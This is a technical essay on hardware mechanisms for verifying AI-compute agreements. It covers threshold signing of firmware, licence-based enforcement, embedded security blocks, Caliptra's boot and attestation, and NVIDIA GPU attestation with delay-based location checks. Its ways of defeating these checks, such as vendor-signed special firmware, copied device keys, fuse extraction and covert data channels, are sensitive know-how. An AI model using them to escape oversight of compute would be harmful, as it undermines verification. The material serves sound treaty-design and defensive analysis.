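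If any one of the five keys can approve firmware (k = 1), the treaty is less well protected than with a single vendor's key, because stealing any of the five is enough.

Governments do not act independently, however. If A, B and C are allies, a threshold of three gives their alliance the same power as a single signing authority. An alliance of s of the n parties cannot install firmware alone if the threshold k is greater than s, and cannot block it alone if k is at most n − s. Both conditions can hold only if the alliance has fewer than half of the parties. With five parties and an alliance of two, k must be 3. With an alliance of three, no threshold prevents both, so the negotiators have to choose which of the two powers the alliance will have.

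Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect major states to insist on a veto over firmware updates. Otherwise, a majority could approve firmware that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by one state, perhaps to force that state to share its technology. To prevent this, the state needs enough votes to block updates alone. If k of n votes are needed to approve an update, blocking it takes n − k + 1 votes, not the n − k they give. Their basic design therefore requires every approver's signature and keeps the number of approvers small, with the smaller states perhaps acting together as one approver. The drawback is that the government least worried about a risk decides whether the chips get a rule against it.

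Petrie and Aarne would also allow the signature threshold to vary with the type of change. Replacing the whole system might take a large majority, while changing a number within an agreed range might take fewer signatures.

An update can also change the list of signers or the threshold itself. This is useful when a state joins or loses its key, but it means that k colluding parties could remove the others from the list in a single update, after which nobody could outvote them. Changes to the list should therefore need at least as many signatures as any other change.

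### What more signatures cannot fix

K-of-n approval protects well against a single vendor or state acting alone, provided that k is at least 2. A vendor's state can still order the company to sign a special version of the firmware, but the chip will reject it unless enough other parties also sign. If k is also less than n, no single party can block a repair.

The approval rule does not protect against whoever wrote the checking program or put the first keys into the chip. In Aarne and Petrie's design, the factory puts the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor when it assembles the device. A factory controlled by one government could install five keys that all belong to that government, and could do so only in the batch meant for one country.

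Aarne and Petrie would counter this with joint supervision of production. Representatives of the main blocs would be present at the factories, chips would go to randomly chosen testing sites, and laboratories would take apart about one finished device in a thousand. If 1,000 devices had been altered, the laboratories would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one of them (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If only ten had been altered, the chance would be 1 per cent. Sampling therefore helps detect large-scale cheating, but Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model may require only one compromised device.

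Alternatively, two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. This resembles Simmons's station with one signing unit from each side. The design protects against a hostile processor, but either bloc could then disable the device by making its own processor misbehave.

### Updates that owners can ignore and updates they cannot

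Once enough parties have signed an update, someone still has to install it. Petrie and Aarne distinguish chips that only attest from chips that must enforce rules. Voluntary updates are enough for a chip that only attests, because each report identifies the set of rules it refers to. If an owner keeps the old version, the verifier can see this in the reports and object. If the chip has to enforce new rules by itself, the owner could escape them by not installing the update.

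Petrie and Aarne propose enforcing rules on AI chips through licences. A licence is a signed message that lets a chip work for a limited time and specifies the oldest firmware version it may run. The guarantee processor stops the chip if its licence expires without a replacement or requires newer firmware than the version installed.

If licences last three months and the parties release version 8 on 10 March, an owner who obtained a licence for version 7 the day before can keep using version 7 until 9 June. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but make more work for owners. Licences do not require an internet connection, and a data diode, a device that passes data in only one direction, can carry them into a data centre without letting anything out. The chip needs a reliable clock, because if it measured time by counting its own operations, an owner could leave chips idle to save up usage.

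A veto becomes much more powerful when firmware or licences expire. If updates are voluntary, a party that refuses to sign new firmware leaves everyone with the old version, but if the old version expires, the refusal stops every chip. Aarne and Petrie consider this especially dangerous if one approver has secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips, since it could then shut down everybody else's by withholding its signature.

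Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the life of existing firmware when the approvers cannot agree on a new version. But after everyone has signed a stricter version, that group could secretly sign an extension of the old one for its own data centres, and the chips there could not detect that the stricter version exists. Aarne and Petrie offer several partial remedies. Chips could attest to their firmware version, although a state might claim that some of its chips got lost in transit. Each approver could also keep its signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that the approver cannot secretly sign two conflicting versions. How such a device would work is, in their words, "a topic for further research". The enforcing design therefore also needs attestation, to check that the approvers are not cheating.

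A chip could also fall back on a permanent, restrictive set of rules when its firmware expires. Small computations would then remain possible whatever the approvers did. But nobody could force owners to correct a mistake in those permanent rules.

### Preventing violations or detecting them

An enforcing chip applies the principle of secure boot to a treaty, preventing violations by blocking any firmware or computation that the approvers have not allowed. An attesting chip works more like measured boot. It does not restrict its owner, but it lets others detect what the owner did, leaving governments to respond.

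Prevention works even against an owner who does not fear punishment, such as a terrorist group. It also helps a verifier know that reports are complete, since a chip that can only run reporting firmware cannot leave part of its work unreported. But prevention requires someone to specify in advance which computations are forbidden, precisely enough for a chip to check. Petrie and colleagues doubt that this is possible for many risks, because whether a computation is malicious often depends on how someone uses the result.

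Detection gives no state direct control over another's chips. It fails if the other states respond too late or not at all.

Aarne and Petrie compare the two with a simple model of two rival states. The value of keeping the agreement is 1. The value of winning an unrestricted AI race is U, the chance that such a race ends in catastrophe for both is p, and the chance that the first state to cheat eventually wins the race, if there is no catastrophe, is w. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. Cheating then pays only if

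U × (1 − p) × w > 1

With U = 1.5 and p = 0.1, the agreement holds as long as w is below 0.74. With U = 2, it holds only if w is below 0.56. These inputs are assumptions, and the result is very sensitive to U.

If a state secretly disables the rules on its own enforcing chips, it builds up a lead while its rival remains bound until it manages to free its own chips. Under an attestation agreement, the rival can abandon the restrictions as soon as it detects the violation. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable.

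There are reasons to doubt this. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that an attestation agreement can collapse suddenly, because every state still has many unrestricted chips. They also concede that a state would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, so cheating may be more tempting than the model suggests. Enforcement would be better if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours, before others could react, but in 2025 they did not find that particularly plausible.

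Petrie and colleagues reach a similar view through a different argument. Dalrymple originally imagined chips that enforce jointly agreed rules without reporting anything, with a permanent limit on what future updates could do. The firmware layer containing that limit could never be corrected, and it would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to recognize one in an update. Petrie and colleagues consider this infeasible for early versions. To protect owners from abusive updates, they would rather use the chips for verification without forced updates, perhaps letting owners choose to bind themselves to a rule for a fixed time.

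### Embedded off-switches

A guarantee processor is a single target, and an attacker who defeats it has defeated the whole mechanism. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed in September 2025 to spread thousands of small "security blocks" across the AI chip instead. Each block controls some simple but essential operation, such as an addition or the routing of data, and performs it only while it has permission. It works as follows:

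1. When the chip receives power, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a new 128-bit random number and sends it out, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever grants permission.
3. The authorizer signs a licence for exactly that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into the circuit. If it is valid, the block increases its allowance.
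5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the block stops working.

The chip stops when it lacks permission to run, without needing a "stop" signal. Petrie and colleagues explain that this matters because the owner controls what reaches the chip and can always block such a signal.

Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would take up 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100. To use a chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the calculations they control.

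Embedded blocks are a stricter form of prevention than secure boot, which lets a chip run indefinitely once it has started. A chip with embedded blocks repeatedly needs new permission, whatever firmware it runs, and loses that permission whenever the power goes off.

This gives the authorizer more power. Anyone who steals the authorization keys can issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroys every copy of the keys, the chips stop for good. Petrie recommends requiring several parties to cooperate to use the keys, keeping backups in different places, and using different keys for different batches of chips. He leaves open who the authorizers should be. Building a key into the circuit also prevents the factory from misconfiguring the key later, but nobody can replace it after a leak, and the parties could not update their list of signers as they could with flexHEG.

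The random numbers could also carry hidden messages out of the host state. Petrie estimates that they amount to about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data, and he acknowledges that this may worry operators of isolated data centres. The host cannot tell a random number from an encrypted message, so a hostile chip could hide about 500 times as much data in each request as in a DSA signature of the kind that worried the designers of the seismic stations. Petrie's alternative block, which forms its number from a fixed identifier and a counter, would largely remove this problem, because the host could predict every number before the chip sent it.

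### Spreading power without a veto

Measured boot could give several parties power over firmware without giving any of them a veto. Suppose a chip runs any firmware its vendor has signed and reports the hash to all five parties, each of which compiles the published source code itself and keeps its own list of reference values. A special version for one country's chips could stay secret only if all five colluded, just as all five would have to collude to install hostile firmware when k = 5. No threshold in the table offers that protection while also preventing a single party from blocking a repair by refusing to sign it, as this arrangement does.

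Several parties can share the power to endorse device keys in the same way. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party that monitors the factory publish its own table of the chips' public keys, so that anyone can compare the tables. A false chip's key would have to appear in every table to escape notice.

Having more parties read the reports does not remove the known weaknesses of measured boot. Hostile firmware may steal a model before anyone objects, the first code the chip runs has to be trustworthy, and a vendor that is the only signer of the firmware can withhold a fix. The host could also release the reports to only some of the parties.

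The parties can also disagree about whether to accept a firmware hash. One of them might reject a harmless update so that it can accuse a rival, so the treaty needs a procedure for deciding which firmware is acceptable. This could be another k-of-n vote, in which each party signs the hashes it accepts. The verifiers' computers, not the chip, would count the signatures. A cautious state could require all five signatures before it trusts a report, while a small state without its own engineers might accept any three. The chips would keep running even if the vote deadlocked.

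## Caliptra, an open root of trust that both checks and records

Caliptra is a small security block that chip makers build into data-centre chips, such as processors, AI accelerators and network cards, as the root of trust. It runs its own firmware only if two parties have signed it, and it records the hashes of the rest of the chip's firmware. Its hardware design and firmware are open source, so any party to a treaty can read the code that does the checking and recording.

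The project began at the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded its technical committee, and the CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group within the Linux Foundation, hosts the source code. Several companies share control of the design, but all four founders are headquartered in the United States, so one vendor state could put legal pressure on all of them.

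According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, chip makers should adopt the published hardware design and firmware without changes. The current revision, 2.1, is a draft with unfinished passages. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) lists Caliptra among the open-source roots of trust that already ship in production, but does not name the chips. A verifier would have to ask each vendor which of its chips contain Caliptra and which version they use, because versions 1 and 2 control very different amounts of the chip.

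### A cold boot, step by step

A cold boot starts the chip from a powered-off state. In the specification, the "vendor" is the company that makes the chip and the "owner" is the company that operates it, such as a cloud provider. Before the first boot, the factory burns a random secret and a hash of the vendor's public keys into the chip's fuses. Other fuses can hold a hash of the owner's public keys and a minimum firmware version.

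In version 1, a cold boot works as follows.

1. The hardware reads the secret from the fuses, where it is stored in scrambled form, and unscrambles it. It derives the chip's first device key from the secret and then erases the unscrambled copy, so that no software ever sees it. Caliptra refuses and records nothing at this point.
2. Caliptra's ROM code starts, as does the ROM code of the larger chip. Nothing checks either of them. If the larger chip has to start other firmware before Caliptra's, it must first send Caliptra a hash of that firmware. Caliptra records the hash without judging it. There is room for eight such hashes, and a chip that exceeds the limit must switch attestation off until the next cold boot.
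3. The larger chip passes Caliptra's firmware to the ROM code, together with a signed manifest, which is a list of the firmware's parts and their hashes. The ROM code refuses the firmware if a signature, a hash or the version number is wrong.
4. The ROM code records the hash of the "first mutable code", the earliest part of the firmware that an update can replace. It also records the hashes of the vendor's and the owner's keys, along with settings such as whether the chip is open to debugging tools and whether rollback protection is on. It then starts the first mutable code.
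5. The first mutable code records the hash of the runtime, the part of the firmware that keeps working while the chip is on, and starts it. The ROM code has already compared the runtime with the manifest in step 3.
6. The runtime receives the hashes of the larger chip's remaining firmware, records them and signs attestation reports. It refuses none of that firmware. Whether the larger chip runs it depends on the vendor's own secure boot.

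In version 1, Caliptra therefore applies secure boot only to itself, and measured boot to everything, including itself.

Caliptra's weak point is that much of its record comes from code outside it. Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Caliptra Security Assessment*, an audit by the security company NCC Group, that another part of the chip has to load Caliptra's firmware, and Caliptra cannot measure the code that does this. They conclude that this loading code is the real root of measurement. CHIPS Alliance lists false measurements sent by the larger chip as a threat but gives no countermeasure.

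### Vendor and owner signatures

Caliptra's fuses hold a 48-byte hash of a list naming the vendor's public keys, rather than the keys themselves. The firmware file carries the list and the keys in use. The list can name four keys for ECDSA, a widely used signature method, and several for a method that should withstand quantum computers. If a private key leaks, the chip can revoke the matching public key by burning another fuse and accept a different key from the list.

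The ROM code checks the firmware file in this order:

- It hashes the vendor's key list and compares the result with the fuses. It then checks that the keys in use are on the list and that no fuse has revoked them.
- It hashes the owner's public keys and compares the result with the owner's fuses, if anyone has burned them.
- It checks the vendor's signature and the owner's signature. Both cover a hash of the table of contents, which in turn contains the hashes of the first mutable code and the runtime.
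- It hashes both pieces of firmware and compares them with the table of contents.
- It applies rollback protection, which a chip maker or owner can turn off by burning another fuse.

Burning the owner's fuses is optional. If they are blank, the ROM code accepts any owner key that arrives with the firmware, so anyone with a copy of vendor-signed firmware can attach their own owner key and signature, and the chip will start. The hash of that key still goes into the record, so a verifier who knows the right key will notice the substitution. If the fuses are burned, the chip will not start with a substituted key.

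With burned fuses, a government that orders the vendor to sign a special version of the firmware also needs the owner's signature. This second signature adds little protection if the owner routinely signs every file the vendor sends without examining it. Because the firmware is open source, the owner can compile it and compare the result with the vendor's file.

### Keys that depend on the code

Caliptra gives each stage of its firmware a different device key that depends on the code. It uses the Trusted Computing Group's Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) method, in which each stage calculates a secret for the next from its own secret and the hash of the next stage's code.

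Let s₀ be the secret that the ROM code starts with. Leaving out some inputs, the later secrets are

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, H(first mutable code) ‖ chip settings)
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, H(runtime))

HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret as input, so only someone who knows the secret can calculate it. The ROM code derives a pair of signing keys from s₁ for the first mutable code. The first mutable code derives another pair from s₂ for the runtime, and passes s₂, but not s₁, to the runtime. Nobody can calculate s₁ from s₂, because HMAC cannot be reversed.

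Suppose the approved runtime is R, and the vendor has signed a special version, R′. The chip runs the same first mutable code before either one, so s₁ is the same. But R and R′ have different hashes, so R′ receives a different secret and different keys. R′ cannot calculate R's secret, because that requires s₁, which R′ does not have.

Each stage also signs a certificate containing the next stage's public key and the hash of the next stage's code. The verifier receives a chain of certificates that begins with the vendor's endorsement of the device key and ends with the certificate for the key that signs the report. If R′ is running, its certificate contains the hash of R′.

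A TPM, the separate security processor described earlier, can use the same attestation key whatever firmware the computer runs, so that only the measurements it signs change. With DICE, the key changes too, which makes it easier to recover from a flaw in the runtime. If an attacker steals the keys of a faulty runtime, the repaired version gets new ones, and the verifier can stop accepting certificates that name the faulty version. An attacker who takes over the first mutable code of a running chip and reads s₁ can calculate the keys of every runtime. Theft of the factory secret is even more serious, because the vendor cannot replace it.

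Caliptra can also replace its runtime without restarting the chip, which matters to data-centre operators because a restart interrupts their customers' work. Since the runtime can change between restarts, Caliptra keeps two records, one of the version running now and one of all versions since the last cold boot. Suppose version B has a serious flaw, and one chip has moved from A to B to C while another has moved directly from A to C. Both now run C, but their second records differ. The verifier replays a log of the updates and compares the result with the second record to learn which chip ran B. Version B could have altered other measurements stored in memory, but it couldn't erase its own entry.

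This partly solves the problem that a chip may report months-old measurements. The verifier sees every update since the last cold boot, but not an attack that took over the running firmware without installing an update.

### Data that only approved firmware can open

Measured boot does not normally stop firmware from running, but it can keep unapproved firmware from reading sealed data. Sealed data is stored so that only a device with particular measurements can open it. Caliptra does not seal data itself, but it can derive another key from its recorded measurements, and a TPM can hold a secret and release it only to a device that proves it has this key.

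Suppose a company stores an encrypted AI model on a server in another country, and the server's TPM holds the decryption key.

1. While the server runs approved firmware, Caliptra derives a key pair from its measurements. The company tells the TPM to release the decryption key only in return for a signature that matches this public key.
2. The vendor's government obtains a special version of the firmware with valid signatures, and someone installs it.
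3. At the next start, Caliptra's ROM code accepts the special version, because both signatures are valid.
4. The special version has a different hash, so Caliptra derives a different key pair. The TPM rejects the signature and keeps the decryption key.

The special firmware runs, but it cannot read the model. In this way the record prevents something that the signature check allowed.

However, this protection applies only when the TPM releases the secret. An attacker who installs the special firmware after that, without a restart, may find the decrypted model already in memory. The chip can also still do any work that doesn't need the sealed secret, so if a treaty limits training, an owner could install special firmware and train a new model from scratch.

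A treaty could require chips to seal the key that signs their usage reports. A chip with unapproved firmware would then be unable to sign reports, and the verifier would notice that they had stopped. Missing reports are easier to recognize than false ones, but sealing the key does not stop the chip from computing.

Sealing also makes legitimate updates harder. Suppose the larger chip started with firmware A and then moved to B and C without a restart. Caliptra's derived key depends on that whole path. After the next cold boot, the chip starts directly with C, so the key is different and the TPM does not release the secret, even though C is approved. To prevent this, the server has to get the public key for the new path from Caliptra before the restart and reseal the secret under it. The firmware running at that point therefore controls which firmware can open the secret next, so a treaty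 that relied on sealing would need rules for resealing as strict as its rules for approving firmware.

### What version 2 adds

Version 1 leaves updates and recovery to other parts of the server. Version 2 can still work this way, which CHIPS Alliance calls "passive mode", but also offers a "subsystem mode" in which Caliptra controls what the rest of the chip may run.

| | Version 1, and version 2 in passive mode | Version 2 in subsystem mode |
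|---|---|---|
| **Caliptra's own firmware** | Refuses it without valid vendor and owner signatures | The same |
| **The rest of the chip's firmware** | Records the hashes that the chip sends | Authorizes only firmware whose hash is in a signed manifest |
| **Updates and recovery** | Other parts of the server handle them | The subsystem handles them |

In subsystem mode, Caliptra first starts its own firmware as described above. It then receives a second manifest listing the hashes of the larger chip's firmware. The runtime checks this manifest with keys that came with Caliptra's own signed firmware, and records the manifest.

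Caliptra next loads the firmware for the Manufacturer Control Unit, a small processor that runs the chip maker's own code. It writes this firmware into memory that the unit cannot yet reach, hashes it, and lets the unit run it only if the hash matches the manifest. The unit then fetches the remaining firmware, and Caliptra checks each piece against the manifest. Updates to a running chip go through the same check.

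When Caliptra approves firmware, it sets a signal inside the chip. The subsystem's own hardware holds back the Manufacturer Control Unit's firmware until that signal is set. The chip maker must build the circuits that make the chip's other processors wait for the signal, and CHIPS Alliance only gives recommendations for these. A verifier who knows that a chip contains Caliptra 2 in subsystem mode therefore still has to find out whether its other processors wait.

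Subsystem mode also reduces the problem that Kisliakov and colleagues described, because Caliptra's ROM code collects its own firmware through a standard interface, but it does not remove the problem. The Manufacturer Control Unit's ROM code starts at the same time as Caliptra's, reads most of the fuses and passes their values to Caliptra, including the hashes of the vendor's and owner's keys. The verifier must therefore also trust this code, which the chip maker writes.

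### An audit and a search by AI agents

Open source code lets outsiders look for flaws, and at least two groups have done so at length. Microsoft hired NCC Group to examine Caliptra in August and September 2023. Two consultants spent a total of 30 working days on the ROM code, the first mutable code and the runtime. Their task did not include the hardware design, although they looked briefly at the circuits that check signatures.

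They reported 26 findings, none of them critical. They rated two as high risk, five as medium, six as low and 13 as informational.

One of the high-risk flaws undermined secure boot. Caliptra's ROM code used a hashing circuit that the rest of the chip could also use, and the lock meant to keep the two apart had a gap. Hostile code elsewhere in the chip could interfere at the right moment and make Caliptra check a clean firmware file but load and run a malicious one. Kisliakov and colleagues recommended removing the rest of the chip's access to the circuit.

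The other high-risk flaw affected attestation. The runtime derives keys for other parts of the chip, and one part could change the inputs to another part's key. A device could then send the verifier a certificate for one key and a report signed with another.

The auditors found that the Caliptra team had fixed the reported flaws by 13 October 2023, except for one informational item, which they list as a risk the team accepted. They praised the choice of Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. However, the code contains hundreds of sections that switch off some of those protections, and the auditors did not have time to review them all.

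The auditors were less satisfied with the defences against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the chip's power or clock at the right moment to make it skip an instruction. Caliptra's software inserts random delays and checks that important functions have run, but developers had to mark each function for protection and had missed some. The auditors recommended hardware sensors instead. These defences matter for a treaty because the host state can keep a chip for months and repeat such an attack until it works.

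MacDonald and colleagues used AI agents to look for flaws in Caliptra and two other open-source projects. One agent examined each source file, another tried to refute the findings, and a third wrote a test to reproduce those that remained. Maintainers of the three projects confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security problems, including 37 in Caliptra's runtime and nine in the code for the Manufacturer Control Unit. Scans of another Caliptra component, which manages the derived keys, produced no findings that passed review.

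The 37 findings include duplicates, because repeated scans with three AI models sometimes found the same flaw. For instance, 24 came from three scans with a single model, and matching those by their place in the code leaves 16. The definition of a security problem was also broad, and included missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with some further ability, such as physical access. When more than one Caliptra maintainer judged the same finding, they agreed only about half the time, and the researchers settled the disputed cases by going back to the code. The researchers are withholding the details until the projects have fixed the flaws, so outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the flaws are.

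The record is clearer for older flaws. MacDonald and colleagues reviewed developers' changes to Caliptra between its March 2026 release and late October, and counted 34 fixes for security flaws in that release. Five of these flaws have entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In one case, the runtime accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender was authorized to send them or whether the memory address was permitted. An unprivileged part of the chip could use this to make Caliptra stop working or to read and write memory it should not reach.

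The agents found at most 17 of the 34 known flaws in any one scan. In a separate test, five scans of the runtime with the same model found 25 different problems, 16 of which appeared in only one scan. A single scan that finds no problems is therefore weak evidence that the code is sound.

Flaws of this kind matter even when everyone has signed honestly, because an attestation report looks the same whether or not someone has exploited them. The verifier needs an up-to-date list of approved versions that are no longer safe. Developers can fix the runtime with an update, but flaws in the ROM code or the hardware stay in every chip already made.

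### A treaty body as the owner

A treaty body could take the owner's role and burn the hash of its own public key into each monitored chip. Every version of Caliptra's firmware would then need signatures from both the vendor and the treaty body, which is k-of-n approval with k = n = 2.

Attestation reports would let other parties confirm the arrangement. They contain the hash of the owner's key and show whether the owner's fuses are in use. If the chip maker's code gave Caliptra a false fuse value, causing it to accept firmware signed by another owner, the report would contain the hash of that owner's key.

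Either signer could also block a repair. Developers made 34 security repairs in about seven months, or roughly one a week. They can combine several repairs in one release, but the treaty body would still need engineers who can review changes quickly all year round. While the treaty body reviews a repair, the flaw stays in the chips, and the host state's engineers can use the published repair to find it.

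Caliptra has fuses for only one owner. If the treaty body is that owner, the cloud company that bought the chip loses control over updates, one reason such companies wanted Caliptra. The company and several governments could share control of the owner's private key through a procedure outside the chip. But the chip would receive only one signature, so it could not verify whether they had followed the procedure.

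The owner's fuses also last as long as the chip. CHIPS Alliance intends the hash to stand for a list of keys, so the owner can switch between them. If the treaty body lost every key on the list, the chips would keep starting their existing firmware, but nobody could ever update it. The specification requires chip makers to control who may burn such fuses, but lets them choose the method. A treaty would need to settle that method before the chips arrive.

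How much the treaty body gains depends on the version. In version 1, the treaty body's signature covers only Caliptra's own firmware. The vendor can still sign special firmware for the rest of an AI accelerator, including any code that counts its computations, and Caliptra only records the hash it receives. In subsystem mode, the treaty body approves the Caliptra firmware that carries the keys for the chip-wide manifest. Before signing, it should check whose keys these are, because if they all belong to the vendor, the vendor can still approve new firmware for the rest of the chip by itself.

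The owner's role also gives a treaty body some protection against copied device keys. A vendor that knows a chip's factory secret can calculate its first device key and forge reports. The threat analysis in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* covers this case. Each chip has fuses for two further random values of 16 bytes, which the owner can burn after delivery. Caliptra mixes them with the factory secret to derive a second device key. The treaty body would proceed as follows:

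1. It receives the chip and has it burn a new random value. The chip should mix the value it receives with a random number of its own, so that even the treaty body's staff don't know the result.
2. It restarts the chip, which now has a new second device key.
3. It records the public key and from then on accepts only reports whose certificates lead back to it.

Someone who copied the factory secret earlier cannot calculate the new key. But in step 3 the treaty body must be sure that it is communicating with the real chip, because someone with the stolen secret could send the treaty body their own key instead. The vendor's certificate cannot prove this, so inspectors would have to be in the room and connect directly to the chip. The method also fails if someone later reads the new value out of the fuses.

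The host state is in a good position to try. CHIPS Alliance says Caliptra should resist attacks through the chip's power supply, clock and radiation, but it excludes attacks that open the chip's package. It asks chip makers to shield the fuses so that reading them destroys the chip. That would be a reasonable standard against a thief or a dishonest employee, but a state that hosts thousands of the chips and has a laboratory for taking them apart can destroy many of them while it learns to read the fuses.

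### From open source to silicon

Anyone can read Caliptra's ROM code and hardware design, compile the firmware, and check whether the hashes match. Each firmware file contains an identifier for the exact version of the source code that produced it, which helps a verifier find the right reference values. None of this shows that a particular chip contains the published design.

The hardware design is text that describes the circuits' logic. The chip maker's engineers combine it with the rest of their chip, convert it into a physical layout, and send the layout to a factory. CHIPS Alliance explicitly excludes several parts of this process from its scope, including work with the factory, physical defences, tests and set-up after manufacture, and certification.

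A vendor could deviate from the published design without changing the attestation report. It could alter the ROM code, or it could leave Caliptra intact and add a circuit in a part of the chip that Caliptra doesn't measure, to copy data out of the accelerator's memory. It could also keep a copy of each factory secret. Under the specification, the chip can generate this secret internally or a machine in the factory can supply it, and a buyer can't tell from the finished chip which method the factory used.

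The vendor also endorses the first device key, as NVIDIA does for its GPUs. During manufacture, Caliptra creates the key and sends the vendor's certificate system a request to sign it. CHIPS Alliance warns that equipment between the chip and that system might replace the request with one of its own.

Unless the treaty uses a verification method that does not rely on a jointly trusted chip, a laboratory would have to check the finished silicon by opening sample chips and comparing their circuits with the design. Caliptra's design is published, unlike that of a proprietary root of trust, so the laboratory would at least have something to compare against. The comparison would still be difficult, because each chip maker's tools turn that design into a different physical layout. The laboratory would also need the vendor's layout files and would have to check that they match the published design.

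## NVIDIA GPUs, where one company signs the firmware and vouches for the record

Caliptra's source code is public, but most of the world's AI training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA, which does not publish its firmware's source code. These GPUs refuse unsigned firmware, record what they start and sign attestation reports, so a treaty could in principle begin with chips already in data centres. However, a single American company, NVIDIA, signs the firmware, certifies the device keys, supplies the reference values and designs the first code the chip runs.

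### How a GPU starts and reports

NVIDIA added attestation to its data-centre GPUs for cloud customers. A bank that rents a GPU, for example, may not trust the cloud company with its data. Before sending any, it wants proof that the GPU is genuine and runs NVIDIA's firmware in a mode that keeps the cloud company out. NVIDIA calls this mode "confidential computing". It first appeared in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations also have it.

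The GPU starts and reports much as the opening section describes. Code built into the chip prevents even the owner from installing firmware that NVIDIA has not signed. The certificates that accompany an attestation report trace back to NVIDIA. NVIDIA also publishes the reference values in two signed files, one for the GPU's firmware and one for the driver, which is the software the server uses to control the GPU.

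The customer can leave the comparison with these values to NVIDIA's online service, and then receives only NVIDIA's verdict. It can also do the comparison itself by running an open-source program on its own computer. But the program accepts NVIDIA's certificates and reference values, so the customer has only confirmed that NVIDIA's statements agree with each other.

This matters little to the bank, which has already decided to trust NVIDIA with its data, but it matters more to a government that distrusts the United States.

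### Four powers under one state's law

NVIDIA, which is subject to American law, holds all four powers over its chips that the opening section distinguished. It shares control of the first code to some extent with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of its AI chips, because a factory could alter a design before making the chip.

If the US government ordered a special version of the firmware for one Chinese data centre, NVIDIA could both sign it and list its hash as a reference value. The GPUs' reports would then match NVIDIA's list, and Chinese engineers would have no source code to compare the firmware with.

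Chinese engineers would still have some evidence. A vendor publishes many firmware versions, but it normally ships each one to customers everywhere. If the engineers kept copies of NVIDIA's list and compared the measurements in their attestation reports with those of GPU owners abroad, they might notice a version that runs only in China. That would show that China was getting different firmware, though not whether the difference was harmful. The comparison wouldn't reveal a backdoor that NVIDIA put into the firmware of every GPU worldwide.

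Checking the reports therefore does not by itself make a foreign verifier less dependent on NVIDIA. That requires someone else to take over at least one of NVIDIA's powers, for example by keeping an independent register of device keys.

### Locating a GPU by the delay of its reply

Governments have so far been most interested in NVIDIA's attestation as a way to enforce export controls. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers bring them in through other countries. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025), Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia. The company imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful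 of GPUs to 10,000.

A verifier can limit where a GPU might be by timing its reply to a message, because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the GPU a request, and the GPU sends back a signed reply. If the reply arrives after a time t, the GPU's distance d from the landmark must satisfy

d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a company says its GPUs are in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark there receives a reply after 5 milliseconds. The GPU is then at most 750 kilometres away. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there would take nearly 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light, and longer through real cables.

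The smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the GPU look farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. Placing a computer in Kuala Lumpur that forwards each request to a GPU in Shenzhen doesn't help, because the forwarding takes time. The time the GPU takes to sign also adds to the apparent distance, so a GPU that needs 10 milliseconds to sign widens the possible area by 1,500 kilometres in every direction.

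The method depends on the device key staying inside the GPU. If the smuggler extracted the key and put it on a laptop in Kuala Lumpur, the laptop would pass the test. A laptop would also pass with a new key that NVIDIA had falsely certified as belonging to a GPU. An export-control agency in Washington can ignore the risk of a false certificate because it has no reason to suspect NVIDIA of forging GPUs on China's behalf, but a Chinese verifier checking GPUs in the United States would have to take that risk into account.

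Satellite positioning would be a poor substitute, since its signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. James Petrie, one of the designers of flexHEG, told Transformer that NVIDIA's documentation shows that its processors already contain the key needed for location checks. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers costing about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million per year in total.

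In December 2025, TRT World reported that NVIDIA had built a version of this method and shown it privately. It was an optional software update that used the GPUs' confidential-computing functions and the delay in communicating with servers run by NVIDIA. Because NVIDIA runs these landmarks, treaty parties would also have to trust it to report how long each reply took. They could avoid this by running their own landmarks, since anyone can send a random number, time the reply and check the signature.

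### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA offers location checks through Fleet Intelligence, a tool for data-centre operators. The operator installs a small program on its servers that reads data from the GPUs and sends them to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, where the operator can see the condition and location of its GPUs. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, noted that the first version could not switch off a GPU or change its behaviour, and that operators could decline to use it.

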